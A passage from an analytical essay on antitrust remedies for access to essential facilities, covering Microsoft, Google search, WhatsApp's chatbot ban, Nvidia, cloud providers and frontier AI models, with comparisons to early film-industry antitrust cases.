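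Microsoft then offered the information at prices the Commission judged unreasonable. It first asked for 2.98 per cent of a licensee's product revenue, or €1.49 million a year for a company with €50 million in sales. In October 2007, a month after losing its appeal, Microsoft replaced the royalty with a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined Microsoft a further €899 million for the delay, and a court later reduced the fine to €860 million.

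The best-known user was Samba, a free program that lets other operating systems share files and printers with Windows computers. Its developers had no sales from which to pay a royalty, and they needed terms that let them publish all their code. They got the documentation in December 2007 through a foundation that paid the €10,000. Samba 4.0, the first version that could replace a Microsoft server in managing a network of Windows users, came out in December 2012, fourteen years after Sun's complaint.

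The European order also required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft could charge the same price for both versions. Computer makers ignored the one without the player, and almost no one used it.

### Google's search data

The government's case against Google's search business, filed in October 2020, ended in a similar order. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown with search results. Google had paid companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine on their devices.

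Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. According to *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026), Google may no longer sign default contracts lasting more than a year or tie its services together in them. It must share parts of its search index and data on how users interact with its results. It must also supply search results for rivals to use in their own products, known as syndication. Only "qualified competitors" are eligible, and a technical committee helps run the scheme. The remedies last six years. The shared data does not include advertising data (Fortune, 2025).

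Judge Mehta refused the government's most drastic requests. Google keeps its Chrome browser and Android operating system because, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard, Mehta thought a forced sale went beyond a liability ruling that mainly concerned distribution agreements. Google may also continue paying to be the default, as long as the deals are not exclusive, because Mehta feared that a ban on payments would badly hurt the phone makers and browser companies that depended on the money.

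Data sharing had a firmer legal basis. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, Mehta treated Google's scale as one of the fruits of its illegal conduct. Exclusive deals brought Google more searches, which gave it more data to improve its results. Making Google share some of that data takes away part of the advantage without breaking up the company.

Generative AI affected Mehta's reasoning in two ways. He worried that Google would use the same methods to protect its AI products, so he extended the ban on exclusive deals to the Gemini app, as MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* reports. But he also found, in a passage Berin and colleagues quote, that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, and he took this as a reason for restraint.

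The argument is reasonable if chatbots do replace search engines. In film, too, the best evidence of access was what the outsiders had achieved before the antitrust ruling. But the argument is a forecast about companies that were still losing money, and Mehta admitted that predicting the future was not a judge's strength. It is also hard to reconcile with the order, since AI companies that are well placed to compete should need Google's data less.

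Both sides appealed. Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing requirements during the appeals, but he refused in May 2026, more than five and a half years after the suit began. He reasoned that data sharing and syndication were "still months away" and that nobody could yet point to concrete harm, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). In October the parties were still disputing how to carry out the order, and Google accused the government of demanding more than Mehta had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

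The appeal could strengthen the remedies or overturn them. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states want to ban Google from paying to be the default, arguing that it could otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position on merit. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

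Other American judges have been just as reluctant to order break-ups. In September 2026 a federal judge in Virginia refused to split up Google's advertising technology business and imposed rules of conduct instead. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies.

### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

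European authorities moved much faster when Meta closed WhatsApp to other companies' AI assistants. Chatbots such as ChatGPT had reached WhatsApp's users through the WhatsApp Business API, an interface that businesses use to connect their systems to the messaging service. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced terms that banned general-purpose assistants starting 15 January 2026, though its own assistant, Meta AI, would stay.

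Italy acted before the ban began. Its competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp, and it widened the case on 25 November. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) records that on 24 December the authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued. Meta exempted Italian users from the ban.

On 16 February Meta began charging developers about $0.0691 for each reply their chatbot sent to an Italian user, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*. A user who received twenty replies a day would have cost the developer about $41 over a 30-day month. The invented company at the start of this section, which could afford one cent a message, would have lost nearly $6 a month on every user.

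GDN Online reports that the European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025, after complaints from the developer of an assistant called Poke, a French start-up called Agentik and a Spanish rival. In February the Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply before a final decision. Meta responded in March by readmitting rivals for a fee across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The Commission regarded the fee as equivalent to a ban. According to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, Meta stopped charging on 13 May, initially as an offer of one free month.

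On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp, within five working days. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives the maximum fine for disobeying as 10 per cent of annual turnover, plus daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Italy closed its own case at about the same time because the Commission had taken over the investigation for Italy.

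Rivals came back within weeks. Poke announced its return two days after the order. *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026) reports that Poke said it would accept reasonable charges and preferred a fee per user to a fee per message. So at least one complainant objected more to the size and form of the fee than to paying at all. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* reports that people could use it without an account. It is not yet clear how many users the returning assistants have gained.

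Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) allows rival assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it. In October 2026 that meant Brazil, Türkiye and the thirty countries of the EEA. Meta still charged them in Brazil. In the EEA they had better terms than other businesses, which Meta had resumed charging for this type of message on 1 October.

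Meta objected to giving companies such as OpenAI free use of a service it had paid to build, and appealed to the EU's General Court in August. It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that their chatbots strained its systems and that its fees had restored real access. The Commission rejected these three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

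The claim about need is the most serious of these. ChatGPT has its own app and website, so OpenAI depends on WhatsApp far less than a railway depended on the bridges at St. Louis. A small company like Poke has a better case because it lacks a famous product that people will seek out. According to legal commentary summarised by PYMNTS, the final decision is likely to depend on whether access is indispensable. But the Commission describes WhatsApp's interface as infrastructure that Meta developed for outsiders and had previously opened to them. That description closely matches the exception in the Android Auto ruling. If the courts accept it, Meta could lose even though its rivals can reach users in other ways.

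### How long access took

The table counts time from the first formal complaint or lawsuit, except for WhatsApp, where it counts from the date each authority opened or widened its case to cover the ban.

| Case | Start | When outsiders could use the facility | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | April 1937 | 1946, through the sale and lease of government plants | About 9 years |
| Paramount | July 1938 | December 1949 to 1957, as the studios gave up their theatres | 11 to 19 years |
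| AT&T | November 1974 | September 1984 to September 1986 | 10 to 12 years |
| Microsoft, US | May 1998 | August 2002, with documentation still incomplete in 2008 | 4 years to the first licences, about 10 or more to full documentation |
| Microsoft, EU | December 1998 | December 2007 | 9 years |
| Google search | October 2020 | Data sharing still months away in May 2026 | More than 5½ years |
| WhatsApp, Italy | November 2025 | No interruption, but a fee from February to May 2026 | 1 month to the order, 6 to free access |
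| WhatsApp, EEA outside Italy | December 2025 | Free from 13 May 2026; ChatGPT back on 13 July | 5 to 7 months |

The WhatsApp cases were quick largely because the authorities used interim measures and did not wait to prove an abuse. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) gives the Commission's reason, which is that a final decision could come after one company had already won the market. The Commission has rarely used interim measures, and its previous order dated from 2019. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) calls them powerful but historically underused.

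Such orders are also vulnerable because they are made quickly. The law firm Steptoe cites a 2001 order that required IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license its system to competitors. An EU judge suspended the order within months. Fox's 1912 injunction against Biograph ended similarly. A company that relies on a temporary order to invest may lose access before it recovers the money.

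The Commission's request was also unusually simple. Meta had run an open interface until January 2026, with working software and free access, and Ribera stressed that it only had to go back to what it had been doing. By contrast, Microsoft had to write documentation that did not exist, and the local telephone companies had to modify their switches.

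## Would a court victory open up AI chips and computing power?

A court victory would probably open up AI chips and computing power only a little. Courts can end exclusive contracts and tie-ins, some of which may be keeping competitors out. But a newcomer's main obstacles are the cost of data centres, manufacturing skills that very few companies have, software written for Nvidia's chips, and export controls. The first three belong to K in the entry condition R > K + L, and a ruling would change K little. Export controls belong to L, but governments impose them and an antitrust court cannot lift them.

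### From lithography machines to the cloud

ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. It also packages AI processors, or accelerators, alongside high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them working. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators on the open market. Cloud companies install these accelerators in data centres and rent out the computing time.

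The shares in the table date from 2025. TrendForce counted them for chip-making, Counterpoint Research for memory and Synergy Research Group for the cloud.

| Link | Leading suppliers | What mainly keeps rivals out | Nearest film counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, the only commercial maker | Know-how, export controls | Kodak's secret film-making processes |
| Chip-making and packaging | TSMC, about 70% of contract chip-making | Cost of plants, manufacturing experience | None |
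| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | Know-how, output sold in advance | Kodak's rule for film shortages |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, with AMD and Google as the main rivals | CUDA software, access to TSMC and memory | The projector tie-in, in part |
| Cloud services | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Capital, cost of switching | Film exchanges and, later, national distributors |

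ASML's position is close to Kodak's in 1909. Kodak kept its methods for making film secret, and ASML depends on skills that it and suppliers such as the optics maker Zeiss have built up over decades. Voiding ASML's patents would not give a rival those skills, just as American chemists did not learn how to make the German products from the seized patents. But the independent film companies could buy film from Lumière, while chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

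The film business of 1908 had no equivalent of TSMC. A producer could start with a camera and a few thousand dollars, while TSMC put the cost of its first three plants in Arizona at more than $65 billion. Money alone isn't enough to match TSMC. Samsung also uses EUV machines, yet it had only about 7 per cent of contract chip-making. TSMC also makes accelerators for AMD and Google, so if Nvidia lost in court, its rivals would still compete with it for capacity in the same plants.

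Memory is scarce, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already found buyers for all its 2026 output. Advance orders like these put new customers last in line, as the shortage clause in Kodak's contract did, even if nobody intends to exclude them.

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025. AMD's took in $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in September 2025, including sales of ordinary server processors. Google's share is harder to state because it uses many of its accelerators, called TPUs, in its own data centres.

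Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. Code written for CUDA needs rewriting or translating before it can run on another company's hardware, and no court ruling could make it run well on an AMD chip. The Trust had no such advantage, because an independent's film ran well on a licensed projector. Nobody had to alter the machine after the Supreme Court voided the notice on it.

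One term in Nvidia's CUDA licence does resemble the projector notice. In March 2024 Tom's Hardware reported that the licence barred developers from reverse-engineering CUDA's output to translate it for other companies' chips. A court could strike out that term. Competitors would still have to write good translation software, but they would no longer risk a lawsuit for doing so.

CUDA has not kept out every rival chip. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe these chips as a challenge to what had been Nvidia's near-monopoly. But Anthropic can afford engineers to rewrite its software for a different chip, which a small company would find harder.

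Cloud companies rent out computing time much as the old film exchanges rented out films. Renting helps newcomers because they don't have to buy a building full of chips. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop AI models, so they compete with some of their customers. The studios that owned first-run theatres had the same conflict of interest.

### Investigations of Nvidia

The U.S. Justice Department began investigating Nvidia under President Biden. It is looking at the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and how it sells chips, including whether Nvidia has pressured buyers, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The antitrust investigation was still under way in mid-November 2026, 杨 (2026) reported in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*, citing a Semafor story.

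The question about pressure on buyers is closest to the Trust's conduct. If a cloud company feared that buying AMD's chips would delay its next delivery from Nvidia, it would have the same reason to stay loyal as a theatre that feared losing its licensed films. AMD would then lose sales however good its chips were. Nvidia says it wins on merit, and the department has published no evidence of threats.

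The department is also examining Nvidia's $20 billion deal with Groq, a designer of chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Companies have to report large mergers to the government, which can try to block them, but a licence followed by some hiring may escape that review. The department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal.

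Nvidia argues in its defence that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. That may satisfy the law, but it doesn't mean Groq can compete as it did before. Groq's founder left for Nvidia, whereas in film, skilled workers moved from the Trust's members to the independents. Courts can block a merger, but they have little power to make a founder return to a start-up.

Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.9 billion. Officials are asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point and a way to hurt rivals. Stan reports that Nvidia promised to keep the site open and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The government therefore has time to act before the companies combine, which is usually easier than separating them later.

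The threat of an antitrust case may already have changed how Nvidia does business. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped financing cloud companies in return for a share of their revenue less than two months after it began doing so. It is hard to say whether this helped competition. The deals gave Nvidia influence over its customers, but they also helped smaller cloud companies pay for chips, which lowered K for those companies. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these firms. If a court banned such financing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google might face less competition.

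French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing, and the country's competition authority later opened a separate case on the company. The authority had warned in its 2024 study of generative AI about the industry's dependence on CUDA. In July 2026 its head of investigations said work on the case was nearly finished but gave no date for a decision, according to Stanciuc's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). If the authority rules against Nvidia over CUDA, it could face the same difficulty the European Commission had with Microsoft, which took years to produce usable technical documentation.

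The European Commission itself cleared Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, without conditions in December 2024.

### China's order to supply

China already has something close to an order giving its companies access to Nvidia's products. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020, China approved the $7 billion purchase on seven conditions, two of them confidential. Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with competitors' products.

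The United States has since restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. Nine months later, it preliminarily found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law and the terms of the merger approval. Nvidia said the findings concerned its compliance with American export controls, which required it to sell less powerful products in China. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that the regulator had not announced final findings by early December 2026. The merger conditions remain binding until the regulator removes them.

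The Chinese regulator can fine Nvidia, but it cannot authorise exports from the United States. Chinese buyers gained more from changes to the American rules. EconoTimes' *Nvidia faces board probe amid scrutiny of China chip sales lobbying* reports that these changes allowed some chips to reach China. The film business's closest equivalent to the export rules was the tariff on imported film stock, but a tariff only raises the price of an import, while an export ban can cut off the supply entirely.

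### Cloud providers

In the main American case over cloud access to date, ChatGPT users filed a class action against Microsoft in October 2025 over a contract that made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. According to Berin and colleagues, the users alleged that the contract restricted the computing power available to run ChatGPT, which raised subscription prices and lowered quality. Microsoft had already loosened the arrangement in January 2025. About two weeks after the users sued, it gave up its remaining right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, and in November OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon.

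This resembles what happened with Kodak in 1911, when an exclusive contract ended by agreement before any court had ruled. The users could still seek damages for what they paid earlier, but a court order against the exclusivity would now do little for OpenAI's supply. The Federal Trade Commission has also looked into Microsoft's cloud business as part of a broad investigation that Bloomberg reported in November 2024.

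The EU's Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission make a large company follow a set of rules without first winning a lawsuit, by naming it a "gatekeeper" between businesses and their customers. Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* reports the Commission's preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure qualified, which would allow it to enforce rules on unbundling and interoperability. The Commission confirmed this on 8 December 2026, and its *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* calls the two services the first gatekeepers in cloud computing.

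The Commission reached its decisions just over a year after opening its investigations in November 2025. It found that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to switch providers, and the companies have six months to comply, according to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*. The rules may help a customer leave Amazon for a smaller provider, but that provider will still need enough chips to serve that customer.

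An inquiry group at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reached similar conclusions in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud services, that data-transfer fees and technical differences discouraged switching, and that Microsoft's licence terms disadvantaged rivals that ran its software on their clouds. The group recommended that the authority investigate whether both companies had "strategic market status", which would allow it to set rules for them. The recommendation did not itself require either company to change anything.

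### What a court could remove

Contracts are the easiest thing for a court to change. It could strike down exclusive supply deals, discounts that depend on avoiding competitors, and any requirement to buy Nvidia's networking equipment to get its accelerators. It could forbid Nvidia to punish customers who buy elsewhere, and void licence terms that stop developers from translating CUDA code. It could also block an acquisition.

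These orders would mostly help companies that already have a product to sell. AMD has working accelerators and could gain customers if Nvidia were using contracts or threats to keep them. That would raise R for AMD, much as the independents gained when theatres stopped fearing they would lose their licences. The same order might change very little for a start-up that has a promising design but no capacity reserved at TSMC.

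Proving a violation could also be difficult. Berin and colleagues point out that courts will have to decide whether chips, cloud services and models form separate markets or one. Nvidia looks dominant in a market for accelerators sold to others, but less so if a court also counts the chips Google makes for itself. A buyer seeking chips from a company that has never dealt with it would also face the limits *Trinko* put on the American duty to deal.

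An order to share would be even harder to carry out while supply is short. A court could tell Nvidia to treat customers equally, but if customers want twice as many chips as TSMC can make, somebody has to decide who goes without. The court could divide the supply by past purchases, which would favour large customers, or set aside a share for newcomers, which would mean taking chips from someone who had ordered them. The railways at St. Louis avoided most of this problem because the bridges could carry more trains.

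### Taking away Nvidia's whole margin

Even after an extreme ruling on price, entry would still be expensive. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of power cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. For that quarter Nvidia reported a gross margin of 72.4 per cent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what it sold.

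If a court somehow made Nvidia sell at that direct cost, the price of the data centre would fall by the fraction

s × g

where s is the share of the total cost spent on Nvidia's products and g is Nvidia's gross margin. Taking $55 billion as the total, s is 35/55, or about 64 per cent. Multiplying by 72.4 per cent gives a reduction of about 46 per cent. In dollars, the saving is $25.3 billion and the data centre still costs $29.7 billion.

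| Total cost before the ruling | Saving | Cost that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25.3 billion | $24.7 billion | 51% |
| $55 billion | $25.3 billion | $29.7 billion | 46% |
| $60 billion | $25.3 billion | $34.7 billion | 42% |

Prices have changed since 2025, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If chips made up 70 per cent of the cost and Nvidia's margin were 75 per cent, the reduction would be about 53 per cent.

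No court is likely to go this far. Nvidia pays for its research and overheads out of its gross margin, and could not design its next chip without it. Its operating profit, what remains after those expenses, was about 61 per cent of revenue in the same quarter. Removing only this profit would save about $21 billion, or 39 per cent of the cost of a $55 billion data centre.

The remaining $30 billion or so pays for land, buildings, power equipment, cooling and the manufacture of the chips. It includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers, which a case against Nvidia would not affect. A lower price would not produce more chips either while those suppliers were working at full capacity. More companies would try to buy the same number of chips, and those with long-term contracts would probably get theirs first.

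A ruling on the camera patent could matter a great deal to the independents of 1910 because K was so small. A saving of $25 billion is far more than anything at stake in the film cases, but most companies that cannot raise $55 billion cannot raise $30 billion either.

The largest companies are also spending amounts that a newcomer could hardly match. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late that month. The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it overstates what they will spend on AI. It is still about a hundred times the $30 billion that would remain in the example.

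AI developers that rent their computing power also make very large spending commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune reported in November 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of sales at that rate. The company evidently expects to grow much larger, and suppliers may want a similar commitment from a newcomer before they build capacity for it.

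### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Costs this high have led some scholars to ask whether AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. In symbols, a market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of production and two companies would split the total output Q into Q₁ and Q₂. Railways are the classic example, because a second track between the same two towns costs a great deal and may carry few extra passengers.

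The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argues that AI has a similar structure. Training a model costs a lot, but answering one more question costs little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. More customers also produce more data, which the company can use to improve its model and attract still more customers.

Goldstein and Salib disagree. They argue that the cost of training is modest relative to the size of the market. By their rough figures, training GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI $1 billion and answering users' questions about $5 billion a year, while the company expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. They also argue that user data now matters less because developers improve models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers. This makes well-designed problems more important than a large number of users.

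Their figures arguably still fit the definition of a natural monopoly. Suppose the cost of answering a question stays the same however many a company handles. One company could serve the whole market for $6 billion ($1 billion for training and $5 billion for answers). Two companies would each have to train a model, raising the total to $7 billion, or 17 per cent more. Four would spend $9 billion between them, or 50 per cent more. But the figures also show that the duplication is affordable, since $9 billion is still well below $13 billion.

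Goldstein and Salib think competition is worth that extra cost. No one knows which approach to AI will work best, so they want many companies to try different ones, even though most will fail. They also point to falling prices. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 when it released the model in April 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A drop that large suggests competition, although a monopolist whose own costs had fallen sharply might also have cut its prices.

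Their other main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion training run would cost $125 million two years later. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's older and weaker GPT-4.

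DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run and is based on a chip rental price of $2 an hour. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as Goldstein and Salib acknowledge. They reply that others can now copy the method without repeating the research. That is a fair answer, but a copier still needs a supplier willing to rent it nearly 2.8 million hours of chip time.

Goldstein and Salib deliberately confine their argument to AI models, and they agree that chips and cloud services look considerably more concentrated. They are unsure how long this concentration will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are challenging Nvidia. They also accept that a powerful company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains from AI even if model developers competed fiercely. Their case against a monopoly in models is therefore compatible with lasting market power at Nvidia or TSMC.

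A related argument is that high costs are not really a barrier where capital markets work well, because a newcomer with a good plan can raise the money it needs. Abbott and Marar make this argument in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, mainly about data, but they apply it to capital in general. AI start-ups have raised huge sums, but some of that money comes from the companies that sell the inputs. Amazon and Nvidia both invested in OpenAI's $110 billion funding round of February 2026. A newcomer that needs money from its suppliers has entered the market, but it may not be free to buy from their competitors.

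### Utility rules and public computing

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, another legal scholar, propose regulating access rather than leaving it to the courts. They draw on the law of networks, platforms and utilities, under which governments have long required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on fair terms. Regulators could apply similar duties to chips and cloud services, and in some cases control prices. They also consider public alternatives to private suppliers. They want governments to act early, because an established monopolist will be better able to resist regulation.

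Rules set in advance have an advantage over lawsuits because they apply from the start, and nobody first has to prove a violation. In the European Microsoft case, outsiders waited nine years for the documentation. A rule set in advance could require cloud companies to offer outside AI developers the same prices and delivery times as their own AI divisions.

Goldstein and Salib object that utility regulation suits industries that change slowly. A regulator that sets quality standards for AI has to guess where the technology is going, and they doubt that anyone can do this well. The objection is convincing for models but weaker for cloud services, because an equal-treatment rule doesn't require a regulator to predict which models will succeed. The concern that such a rule could discourage investment is harder to answer. Grajek and Röller found that European telephone companies invested less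 under stricter access rules, and a shortage of data centres would hurt newcomers most.

Governments can also buy computing power themselves. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened fully in 2025, gives researchers access to 5,448 Nvidia chips. Since January 2024, a US pilot programme has offered researchers computing time from government and private suppliers. The EU has proposed a €20 billion fund to support up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

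These programmes reduce K for the people who get access, but they are small compared with private spending. Divided equally, the EU fund would provide €4 billion for each site, less than a tenth of Huang's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre. Private investors would have to supply the rest. Public buyers also depend on the same suppliers as everyone else, so their orders may strengthen Nvidia's position unless they choose other chips.

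Goldstein and Salib doubt that public funding would achieve much, because private investors already invest so much in AI and skilled staff are scarce. That is a good reason not to expect a state-funded rival to OpenAI. Public funding could still help university researchers, because investors have little reason to pay for work that won't earn a profit, and a few thousand chips can make a real difference to them. To bring in new competitors, a government would have to offer far more, as the United States did with its wartime aluminium plants.

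## Would a court victory open up frontier models and their weights?

A court could order a developer to keep serving a customer, and a European court might also order better terms for that customer. No court is likely to make a developer hand over a frontier model's weights. Outsiders can instead use open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months. These models serve outsiders much as Lumière's film stock served the independents, although publishing weights is far harder to undo than selling film.

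### How developers control their models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent. Customers send requests through an app or a paid programming interface (an API) and receive only the answers.

The law protects the weights mainly as trade secrets. A company can sue anyone who steals valuable information that it has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A trade secret has no fixed term, so a rival cannot wait for it to expire, as film producers could with Edison's patents. But a rival may legally reach the same result independently. Kodak protected its methods of making film stock as trade secrets, and none of the rulings on Edison's patents affected them.

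In their standard contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic bar customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Training one model to imitate another's answers, called distillation, can cost far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fake accounts to collect millions of answers from its Claude models.

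The ban on training rival models on a developer's model's answers resembles the notice on the Trust's projectors, except that the ban rests on contract. In 1917 the Supreme Court did not decide how far a contract could bind a buyer. A court could still hold that a dominant developer's ban restrained trade, and rivals could then train on answers they had openly paid for. The developer might respond by raising its prices or showing less of the model's reasoning.

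Developers also reserve some versions of their models for approved users. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A company that Anthropic turns down may have the money and skills to use Mythos 5.2 and lack only permission.

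### Google's transformer patent

Patents play a small part in restricting access to frontier models. In 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text by calculating how strongly each piece bears on the others. In October 2019 Google received a patent on the design that runs until about 2038.

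The patent's main claim describes a system with an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Most chatbots use only a decoder, so they may fall outside that claim. However, Google obtained another patent on decoder-only models in 2023. No public record shows Google suing a rival over either patent. Aidan Gomez, an inventor named on the first patent, now runs a competing developer, Cohere.

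Google would have several reasons to hesitate. Its rivals have patents of their own and could sue back, as Biograph did to Edison in 1908. The Supreme Court's *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) made it easier to attack software patents as abstract ideas. The Trust's camera suits relied on quick injunctions, but since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent owner that wins has had to show that money would not be an adequate remedy before it can get an injunction.

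The transformer patents therefore add very little to L in the entry condition R > K + L, so a ruling against them would bring in few newcomers. That could change if Google started to enforce them or sold them to someone who would. The Latham patent also lay unused until Biograph bought it.

### An order to keep serving a customer

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it had been supplying directly to Windsurf, a coding start-up, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also cited a shortage of computing power.

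Under *Aspen* and *Novell*, a customer that lost access, as Windsurf did, has a stronger claim in American law than a company that never had it. But the customer would struggle to show that the developer sacrificed profit to harm competition, because a developer short of computing power can sell the same capacity to someone else.

The customer would also have to prove monopoly power. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said concentration did not seem to be a problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Goldstein and Salib count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the very front. Even on their count, the customer would find it hard to show that any one lab has a monopoly.

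American enforcers have not ruled out such cases. Jody Godoy of Reuters reported that Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, called exclusion from "key inputs and distribution channels" a legitimate subject for investigation.

If the customer won, the court would still have to decide whether its order covered the developer's next model. William Fox needed new films from Biograph every week. A coding company likewise needs new models, because its own customers can switch to a competitor that has them. The winner would also still depend on a supplier that sells competing products.

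### An order to serve everyone on equal terms

Equal terms may not help much if they apply only to outside customers. Suppose a developer sells its own coding tool for $100 a month, and a start-up uses the developer's model to sell a similar tool at the same price. Each user uses 40 million tokens a month. The developer charges outsiders $2 per million tokens, so the start-up pays $80 per user for tokens and, with $30 in other costs, loses $10 on each user every month.

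If running the model costs the developer $0.50 per million tokens, its own tool costs $20 in computing and $30 in other expenses, leaving a $50 profit. Charging every outsider the same $2 would change nothing for the start-up, which breaks even only at $1.75. At $0.50, the start-up would earn as much as the developer's tool does but contribute nothing to the cost of training the model. A court would have to choose a price in between.

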